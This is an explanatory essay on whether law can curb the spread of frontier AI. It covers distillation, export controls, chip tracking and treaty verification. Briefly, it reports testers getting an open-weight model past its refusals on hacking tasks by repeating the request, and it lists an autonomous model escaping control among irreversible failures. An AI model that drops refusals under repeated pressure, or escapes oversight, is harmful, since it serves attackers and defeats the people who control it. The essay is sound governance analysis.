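# Can regulation limit the spread of powerful AI? The debate, and the case for staged release, restricted access and monitoring

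## What regulation would have to contain

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, export rules and international agreements through which governments try to control what AI systems can do, who builds them and who may use them. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and laws on the developers of the most advanced models took effect in California and New York in 2026. Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, counted about 370 AI measures before American state legislatures that year. Koonin, a former US under secretary of energy now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that law can hold back the development of more capable systems, because whatever one country forbids, somebody beyond its reach will build, steal or copy.

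### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of its connections when it makes mistakes. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally, they build it into a product, with a chat window, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests.

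All of this uses computing power, or compute, which engineers often count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Pre-training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model for any one user takes far less compute, so anyone who has the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model without having paid to train it. Most of the difficulty in limiting the spread of powerful AI comes from this gap between the compute needed for training and for use.

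Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet. The provider can screen requests, ban a customer, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. This lets a hospital or a ministry keep its data on its own machines, and no foreign company can cut it off. But the developer gives up control. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates a developer's power to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for open-weight ones.

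Few organisations can afford to develop powerful AI models. According to the United Nations panel, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

### Four routes to a new holder

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors. An AI capability can spread in four ways, which differ greatly in cost and in what a government could do about them.

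A company or a state can develop a comparable model independently. Koonin points out that the basic network design, the technique of training on human feedback and the laws that predict how ability grows with scale are all published. A newcomer lacks chips, data and engineers. The United Nations panel found that a single supplier holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the chip supply chain: ASML for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC for leading-edge production and Nvidia for design. Governments with authority over those firms therefore have some control over independent development.

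Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, but still needs chips to run it. Weights are files, and Koonin notes that a thief can copy them in seconds and send them across the world without moving any physical object.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned one model on another's reasoning for about $10,000, excluding the cost of pre-training. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges out of its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, three US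 security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusation to six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which describes distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and the technique common practice. All parties agree that distillation transfers ability, but each has something to gain from its version of events, and it is hard to establish from outside how much ability the Chinese firms gained this way.

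Open release is the simplest way for a model to spread, because the developer distributes it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once weights are public, nobody can recall the copies or monitor what people do with them on private machines. In July 2026 the institute found that, on cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight models it had tested matched closed models only four to seven months older.

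The routes are also connected. DeepSeek and Z.AI, both on the American agencies' list, publish weights, so anything they extracted from a hosted American model can spread to anyone who downloads those weights. A law that blocks one route may do very little to limit spread through another.

### Containment, as Suleyman uses the word

Much of the argument about stopping the spread of powerful AI uses terms from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Suleyman and Bhaskar, defines containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". A longer definition from the book, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, extends this to any stage of development or deployment. This is a very large ambition, because a society that had contained AI could steer both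 the research and the products, and stop either.

The first chapter of Suleyman's book is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". The argument that containment is not possible is partly historical. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and then they spread widely. Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, gives the example of the printing press. Europe had one when Gutenberg built it in the 1440s and around a thousand fifty years later. The argument also rests on motives, since states want military and economic advantage, companies want profits, and researchers want to publish. The argument that containment must be possible is that failure would be intolerable. That may well be true, but high stakes do not make containment feasible. Suleyman knows this and offers the book's ten steps as a start rather than as proof that containment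 can work.

Suleyman (2023) argues in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* that regulation is essential but insufficient, because it does not stop determined wrongdoers or accidents, replace the money at stake, or remove a state's strategic reasons to press ahead. He therefore also calls for technical safety work, audits, changes in company culture and public pressure. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he argued that governments should license powerful AI systems, and gave commercial aircraft, which operate under very strict licensing, as an example of containment that worked.

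Containment is broader than three ideas it is easily confused with. Nonproliferation aims to keep a dangerous capability out of most hands indefinitely, while containment can allow wide use if society keeps control of it. A pause stops development for a time, whereas Suleyman writes that the aim is "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled". Isolating a program means running it in a sealed computing environment, an engineering measure he would reserve for things like rogue malware. The meaning of "containment" has since shifted a little. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes having to "contain and align" a system that continually improves itself, which concerns control of the machine more than its spread among people.

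The historical half of Suleyman's argument presents technology as a succession of waves. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, reviewing the book in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), wrote that professional historians of technology would criticise this picture as simplistic. They don't elaborate, but one weakness is that a list of foundational technologies consists, almost by definition, of technologies that spread. It includes ploughs and telephones but leaves out whatever stayed rare or died out. Such a list therefore cannot show that technologies must spread, or that nobody can affect how fast they do.

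Suleyman partly corrects the wave metaphor himself. He grants that nuclear weapons are a partial exception, though an uneasy one given the accidents and near misses. He also proposes questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain: whether it has one purpose or many, whether it is physical or digital, how fast its price is falling, whether safe alternatives exist, and how much strategic advantage it confers. For example, governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerant chemicals, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes were available. AI looks hard to contain on nearly all of these questions. Hardware is the exception, because advanced chips need scarce machines, materials and expertise, which Suleyman thinks will help containment in the near term. These questions are a much better guide than the wave metaphor because they point to particular things a law might act on.

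### The legal tools

Five kinds of legal measure recur in the debate, and they act at different points.

- Approval before release forbids a developer to offer a model until a regulator has examined it and agreed. The United States has been wary of this: an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and, as Koonin notes, expressly ruled out any reading of it as authority for mandatory licensing.
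- Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of particular goods and technology, such as advanced chips, to foreign countries or buyers.
- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model falls under a rule or a ban. It stands in for capability, which nobody can measure before the model exists.
- Disclosure duties oblige developers to report such things as test results, safety plans and incidents to a government body or to the public. The California and New York laws are mainly of this kind.
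- Treaties bind governments to one another, and depend on each government to enforce the promise at home.

The tools combine. A treaty could adopt a compute threshold, for instance, and export controls could make the threshold harder to evade.

### Use and development

Koonin argues that the phrase "regulate AI" conflates two projects. The first is governing how people use AI within a country, in lending, medical diagnosis, policing or driverless cars. Koonin considers this feasible, notes that it is under way, and does not contest it. The second is governing the research and huge training runs that produce more capable systems. Koonin sees hard limits on this, because outsiders cannot verify what a developer is training, states will not surrender an advantage, and the benefits of AI make restraint unpopular. In Koonin's view, it is a mistake to treat the feasibility of the first project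 as evidence that the second is feasible.

Koonin supports some rules for developers, recommending that the United States require frontier laboratories to document their models' capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body, and to secure their weights. Koonin claims that such duties create accountability inside one jurisdiction but do not constrain development worldwide. However, Koonin overstates how many actors work at the frontier, describing its development as the work of dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions, for which a credit card and a cloud account will suffice. That is a fair description of who can train or adapt a useful model, but the United Nations panel finds only a handful of actors at the frontier, nearly all in two countries. A law aimed at the newest and most expensive models therefore has far fewer targets than a law aimed at every model of a given ability.

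The distinction is clearest with hiring tools. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and the rankings disadvantage women. The employer is easy to find, the applicants can complain, and a court can order the employer to produce records, pay damages or end the practice. The law governs the hiring decision, so it applies no matter who trained the model or whether its weights are on a million laptops. It would still apply if a foreign laboratory built a better model the next day. Enforcement may still be poor for other reasons, but the spread of models does not prevent it.

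*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, states that frontier agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can already identify previously unknown vulnerabilities in software. Defenders use that ability to repair flaws and attackers use it to break in, and their work may look much the same until the attack. Breaking into computers is already a crime, but attackers hide, often abroad, and enforcement comes after the damage. Attention therefore shifts from the person who misuses the model to the company that supplies it.

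What a supplier can do depends on how it released the model. AISI tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on a set of hacking tasks. The model sometimes refused, but it complied when the testers repeated the request a few times. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as a leading closed model from less than seven months earlier, though neither faced active defenders. Based on such progress, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that nobody can any longer confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That is right about the abilities open models already have, but it goes too far if it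 means that access to newer models no longer matters. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would reproduce the jump in ability it had seen in April 2026 from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The second case shows that Koonin's division omits the decision about release, which comes between training a model and using it. An identifiable company, usually in a country with courts, decides whether to publish the weights, keep them on a server, or admit customers gradually. Even if a government cannot stop such a model from being trained somewhere in the world, it may still have considerable influence over how the companies within its reach release it.

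Whether AI can be regulated is at least three questions. The first is whether law can stop a capability from existing, which would require every able developer in the world to refrain or fail. The second is whether law can delay the spread of a capability from its first holder to others. This can succeed in part. Suleyman recommends export controls because they buy time, and a few months' delay may be valuable to people who have software to repair, even though it would count as failure under a policy of nonproliferation. The third is whether law can shape how the holders behave, including what they test, whom they give access, what they report and how well they guard the weights. A disclosure duty can do that for a company in California, but it does not bind a laboratory in another country.

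## Whether AI development can be detected and verified

Governments would need a treaty to hold a foreign laboratory to any limit, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Koonin thinks they could not get that proof. The first premise of the sceptical argument is that nobody can enforce rules on AI development, because development leaves nothing to inspect.

### Three technologies and the traces they leave

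Koonin ranks three technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them, with nuclear weapons the easiest. A country that wants a bomb needs enrichment plants or reactors, and uranium or plutonium that somebody has to mine, process and ship. Satellites, seismic instruments and air samples can pick up signs of this work, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have buildings to visit and material to count. Even so, Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded the inspectors for a time.

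Biological weapons are in the middle. They need no heavy industry, only a sophisticated laboratory, expertise and the right organisms or DNA. But companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for the sequences of known pathogens, and a government would leave evidence if it ran large trials on animals or people, or vaccinated its own population before an attack. Koonin adds that AI is weakening DNA screening, because models can help design novel sequences that may not match anything in the screening databases.

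AI comes last, with "no sequence to flag, no trial to observe". Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) trained on rented cloud servers. Koonin claims that an outside observer could not distinguish the training from a weather forecast running on the same machines.

Arms controllers ask whether inspectors have found all the relevant equipment, and whether the equipment they know about is doing what its owner declared. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls these completeness and correctness. An inspector could do well on one and badly on the other. The weather example concerns correctness, while Koonin's claim that a bedroom or a bunker can now be a laboratory concerns completeness.

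The scale also suggests that detectability brings control, but traces help only if somebody has the right to investigate them. Biology is a poor example of such control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it.

### What a frontier training run needs

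Seventy billion parameters is small by current standards. The Chinese company Z.AI designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If a developer rents a cluster, the company that owns it also knows how many chips the developer is using and who is paying. Training leaves some physical trace as well. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues showing that the rhythm of a facility's power draw distinguishes training a model from running one. This is evidence against the idea that all computing looks the same from outside, though it doesn't compare training with weather forecasting.

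The best reply to Koonin, though, is that the hardware for training a frontier model is too big to fit in a bedroom. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts it at 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Researchers often count in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and 10,000 of those draw about 10 megawatts day and night.

AI chips come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that ASML and TSMC dominate the supply chain, and that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. China is trying to build its own supply, but *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

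A few companies also own most of the finished chips. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Inspectors with access to the data centres of a dozen firms would see most of the world's capacity.

The big owners hold most AI chips, but not all of them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. Even if the big owners keep their share, a missing 1% is therefore a much larger number of chips each year.

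### A regime to restrain training

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and bases his plan on a draft treaty by colleagues there. He does not ask governments to stop AI now. He asks whether they could do so later, if they came to think that further development posed unacceptable risks. The regime has six parts:

1. States ban training runs above a compute threshold.
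2. Owners move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
3. Monitoring devices and inspectors check that nobody uses those chips for banned training or tampers with them.
4. Governments track chips from the factory, so that new ones go only to monitored sites.
5. States restrict research that would undermine the threshold, such as work on getting the same ability from less compute.
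6. Each country enforces all this at home and lets rivals verify it.

People could keep using existing models. Barnett also argues that a government needs much the same capabilities for milder aims, such as slowing development or requiring certain safety techniques, if it wants to be confident that everyone complies. A government that relied on legal liability or company reports could manage with much less.

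The third part is the most relevant to the weather example. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight verification proposals, list the tools: resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms built into the chips, and rerunning declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, the owner switches the chips off and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think the problem of monitored chips can be solved.

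Unplugging chips prevents them from being used for training, but it also stops useful work such as medical diagnosis. It would be more valuable to let ordinary work continue while ruling out forbidden training. Barnett says the mechanisms for this still have to get beyond prototypes and withstand attack by a state. If someone subverted them, or rivals merely suspected it, that could be enough to undermine an agreement.

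### Why running a model is harder to police

A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so Barnett wants to stop anyone from training a dangerous model rather than control its use afterwards.

As Parshall describes it, the MIRI draft treaty would leave clusters unregistered up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, with a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1,000 gigabytes, so an unregistered cluster could hold one of today's best open models. Stopping people from running a dangerous model of that size would be hard, because governments would have to monitor machines that a small business or university department might own.

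A government also can't undo the training. It could order the company to delete the weights, but even if the company complied, no rival could be sure, because developers spread copies of a model across many chips during training and save intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Koonin's comparison with uranium holds up well here, since inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium and watch it leave but can't show that a file has no copies.

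### How governments could lose the option

Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each would be.

| What goes wrong | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Someone subverts the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
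| The compute threshold | | Training spreads over many small sites; limits on research fail | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods need less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; an autonomous one escapes control |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody deters violations | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shifts | |

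These ratings are one researcher's judgement and aren't based on measurements, but they follow a sensible pattern. The irreversible entries involve knowledge or software, which people can copy and can't reliably take back. Governments can reverse their decisions about inspection. Hardware falls in between. A state could dismantle a hidden facility if it were willing to, but Barnett thinks that chips spread widely among small owners might be impossible to recover.

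The failures also make one another worse. If a million chips go missing, a new technique for training across small sites becomes much more dangerous, because whoever has the chips could use it.

Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or how to recognise a point of no return in advance, so he concludes that governments should act early. A sceptic could answer that governments also cannot tell whether they are already too late. That would be a good objection to an expensive programme, but most of what Barnett wants at this stage is modest. He would have governments locate existing chips, keep chip-making equipment in few countries, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. These measures would be useful even to a government that only wanted its export controls to work.

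### Finding chips that nobody declared

Checking that nothing has been hidden is harder than monitoring what is already known. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the clusters that mattered became smaller, governments could still monitor known chips and new production but could no longer find hidden clusters.

Satellites are good for spotting the largest AI data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the coolers resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

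But their figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, enough for a frontier training run. Paper records reduce this uncertainty a little. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and they think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for.

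Distributed training is the strongest technical reason to doubt that AI development can be detected and verified. Normally the chips in a training run exchange updates after every batch of data, so developers put them close together. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of the model and compare results only occasionally, over ordinary internet connections. A developer could then use many small sites instead of one large one. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify this as the core difficulty with exempting small clusters from monitoring.

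*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller for the most sceptical view, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The review also warns that frontier training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

The evidence for this is so far small in scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The largest of these is about a three-hundredth of the size of Z.AI's planned flagship. Distributing the training also does little to reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and each site must hold a full copy of the model in memory. Mueller may be right about the 2030s, but a frontier developer today needs thousands of specialised chips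 from a supply chain that governments can watch.

Electricity use may also reveal small sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, and keep drawing it all night. Almost no ordinary building uses power so steadily. Utilities already look for smaller loads. Sacramento's utility flagged customers averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts and sent the lists to the police. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at thousands of sites, each using roughly as much as a 16-chip cluster would. The utility BC Hydro cut the theft by over 80% by comparing readings along its network.

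An operator could still hide a cluster within a larger customer's consumption, and only a visit would find it. Many of Parshall's scenarios require about 30,000 visits a year. That would take a lot of inspectors but would hardly amount to a police state, since the US workplace-safety agency already carries out roughly that many.

The bigger weakness is that the method works best for a government searching its own territory for private offenders. A state hiding its own project would control the electricity records, so foreign inspectors would need independent access to the grid, which would be a large concession for a rival to make. Parshall also leaves aside sites that generate their own power.

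### What chip controls have achieved

The American effort to keep advanced chips out of China is the closest thing to a real test of hardware control. The United States introduced broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute.

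The range around that estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. The second estimated sales on China's grey market, where selling the chips is legal. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but the first depends on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, a figure influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

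Two cases account for most of the documented chips. Prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the Justice Department charged a Chinese executive with diverting servers on Megaspeed's behalf. The department added the charge to the Supermicro case, so Epoch AI, which had counted the two cases separately, may have counted some chips twice.

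In the new charges, prosecutors allege that the conspirators used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). No court has yet tested this. If it is true, inspectors cannot verify where chips are by counting servers in a warehouse, and will need chips that can prove their identity. Barnett wants future chips to work only if they securely report their location. Today's export controls mostly regulate the sale and do little to track the chip afterwards.

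Smuggling on this scale would seriously undermine a treaty that banned large training runs, since 660,000 H100s in one place could support several of them. It is less damaging to a policy of delay. By Epoch AI's figures, the smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies that China had roughly a tenth of the total even with them. Heavy spending by American companies explains part of that gap, so the controls don't account for all of it.

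Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting the chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this kind of remote access as the easiest option for restricted buyers. On November 19, 2026, the United States moved to close the loophole with a new rule. The Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

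The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Linked data centres count together, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

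The same rule formally removed an export classification for model weights that dated from January 2025. Washington has thus extended its control over hardware while dropping a control on files, which fits the fact that hardware is easier to police. But its hardware policy is inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China gives Chinese developers high-end computing power they would otherwise lack.

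It is too early to measure the effect of the remote-access rule, but The Business Times has reported some forecasts. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and people familiar with the matter said it expects this to become a year or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely. One source said the rule could also push Z.AI's flagship into 2027, although stronger safeguards against distillation had already delayed it. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which a rule with licences and a threshold may not produce. Even if the forecasts prove right, Moonshot will still release models, though less often.

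### What can be verified depends on the limit

Treaty proposals differ by a factor of 1,000 in how much training compute they would allow, and this difference matters more to verification than any particular inspection technology. Two of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, while the MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Parshall calculates that completing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s, drawing as much power as 26,000 homes. Koonin's premise is weak at that size. Satellites can find such a site unless its owner takes great trouble to hide it, and inspectors with access could check what it was doing. But the number of chips needed falls roughly in proportion to the compute limit. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator with two years to spare would need about 20 H100s, which would be harder to find because they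 use only as much power as 26 homes.

A high limit on training compute is much easier to verify, but it may permit the models people worry about, especially as better algorithms get more from the same compute. A low limit gives more protection, but verifying it requires a far more intrusive system, and states would have to admit inspectors. The argument that AI development is too hard to detect is strongest against low limits, and it will apply to higher ones as training becomes cheaper.

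For weights that have already spread, no training limit helps, and here Koonin is right that an inspector has almost nothing to find.

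## Whether states and companies would accept limits

Even a limit that inspectors could check would work only if governments were willing to adopt it and keep to it, and Koonin doubts that enough of them would be. In his view, states keep agreements only while they lose little by doing so, and AI is too useful for any public to put up with restraint for long.

### Agreements that become costly

Koonin's main precedent is climate policy. Governments reached agreements in Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, but some later withdrew or quietly revised their targets, and others reported compliance while emissions kept rising. He argues that this happened because the costs of cutting emissions come early and fall on identifiable groups of voters, while the benefits come late and go to every country, including those that did nothing. AI adds a military reason to break an agreement, because the leading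 country gains an advantage in intelligence, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Outsiders can see whether a democracy with open research and independent courts is complying, but not whether a secretive state is, so he expects a treaty to restrain only the democracy.

The objection about secrecy holds only where nobody can check the secretive state, so it counts much more against a low compute threshold than a high one. The climate record is also weaker evidence against agreements than it looks, because Koonin compares emissions with what governments promised rather than with what emissions would have been without an agreement. Countries also have a stronger reason to act alone on AI than on climate. Most of the benefit of one country's emission cuts goes abroad, but a country that stops its own laboratories from losing control of a system protects its own people first, so some restraint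 would be in its interest even without a treaty.

Koonin concedes that nonproliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without preventing it, and credits sustained pressure from the United States and its allies. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) opposes a treaty for AI similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It counts five nuclear-armed states when that treaty was ratified and four more since, and gives most of the credit for restraint to American promises to defend allies. Four new nuclear states in more than half a century is a very good result for a policy of delay, though both sources offer the record as a warning. If the promises did more than the treaty, countries will want something valuable in return for holding back on AI.

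Timing is a bigger problem. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) point out that the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and only after the worst of the confrontation had passed. They also find the record of the biological and chemical weapons conventions discouraging.

### When cheating pays

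*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) makes the self-interest premise more exact by modeling AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone held back. Everyone defects if the game is played only once, but when it is repeated, players can threaten to stop cooperating with anyone who defects, which can be enough to keep them all cooperating.

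The standard version of this calculation is short. Suppose a country gains *R* a year while everyone keeps to a limit, *T* a year while it cheats undetected, and *P* a year once the limit has collapsed, where *T* is the largest and *P* the smallest. It values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, and its rivals need *n* years to discover the cheating. Keeping to the limit pays if

*d*ⁿ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

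With gains of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, a state does better by keeping the agreement when rivals would discover cheating within six years, but better by cheating when they would need seven. Inspection may therefore lead a self-interested state to keep a promise it would otherwise break.

The formula assumes that the other side can still retaliate when it finds out. If a secret lead of a few years let one country permanently disable its rival's defences, the threat of retaliation would no longer work. That possibility is the best reason to think AI is harder to limit than emissions. Dasdan also compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and judges it less favourable for arms control on most of them, though these are one author's qualitative ratings.

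The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed arms races as a stag hunt, in which a state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the others to. Which game describes AI depends on what leaders fear most. Ian Bremmer, who wrote an essay on AI governance with Suleyman, argued for GZERO Media in 2023 that Washington and Beijing each feared the other gaining an edge more than they feared AI itself. Leaders with those priorities face a prisoner's dilemma. If they instead think an uncontrolled system could kill their own citizens along with everyone else's, they are closer to a stag hunt and lack assurance that other states will hold back.

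### Whether racing protects a lead

If rivals will defect anyway, one policy is to stay ahead of them. Koonin wants the United States to treat leadership at the frontier as an objective in itself, and calls regulation that slows only the West "strategic abdication". Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules for speed gains very little, because the lead doesn't last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

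Those figures are from 2025, and a small gap in test scores can hide a larger one in practical use. But newer estimates are also in months rather than years. AISI's estimate for hacking was four to seven months. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to eighteen months.

Fast copying undermines the claim that moving quickly brings lasting security, but it doesn't show that a country can safely slow down alone. It also fits badly with Koonin's own position, because if capable models are coming to everyone regardless, leadership gives a country an advantage of months at most. A leader that pauses will be overtaken if its followers would make the same progress independently. It loses much less if they depend on distilling its models and reading its papers, because they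 will then slow down too. Chinese laboratories probably do some of each, and nobody outside them knows the proportions.

Abiri also disputes that rules slow companies down. He cites a US government pilot in which 67% of participants said a risk-management framework had streamlined their work, and a 15% rise in funding associated with a supervised trial scheme for financial start-ups. Both schemes were meant to help companies, so they are poor evidence of how a cap on training would affect them.

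### Who would oppose a lasting limit

Few people lose anything they value when their country forgoes a nuclear weapon. Koonin argues that AI is different in kind, because restraint means giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and better weather forecasts. Oncologists, farmers, teachers and programmers would oppose restraint, and he thinks no administration could resist them indefinitely.

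Whether states and companies would accept a limit depends on what it takes away. A ban on larger training runs would leave existing models in use. Oncologists, for example, would keep their current tools and lose only improvements that nobody has yet seen, and people rarely campaign hard for something they have never had. Investors are more likely to fight a ban, because they have already paid for future models. Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI rules, raised more than $125 million in a year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

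Ferguson, however, cites a 2026 poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the rapid development of AI and 76% thought it needed regulation. The concern crossed party lines, with 60% of Trump voters sharing it and almost 80% of them wanting more regulation. Koonin answers that Americans object to how companies and officials use AI, and to its energy needs, but not to their country leading its development. The widespread concern about the speed of development is evidence against this, but respondents can say that AI is moving too fast without weighing the drawbacks of slowing it. To test Koonin's prediction, a pollster would have to mention drawbacks such as slower drug discovery or a Chinese lead.

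Some of the opposition already restricts the supply of compute. According to Ferguson, local campaigns blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. Residents who worry about electricity bills may not care who leads in AI.

### Whether a laboratory could leave

Another weakness of national law, in Koonin's view, is that an AI company can escape it. A bank can't, because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, all of which a government can withhold. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, distribute its work or publish its weights.

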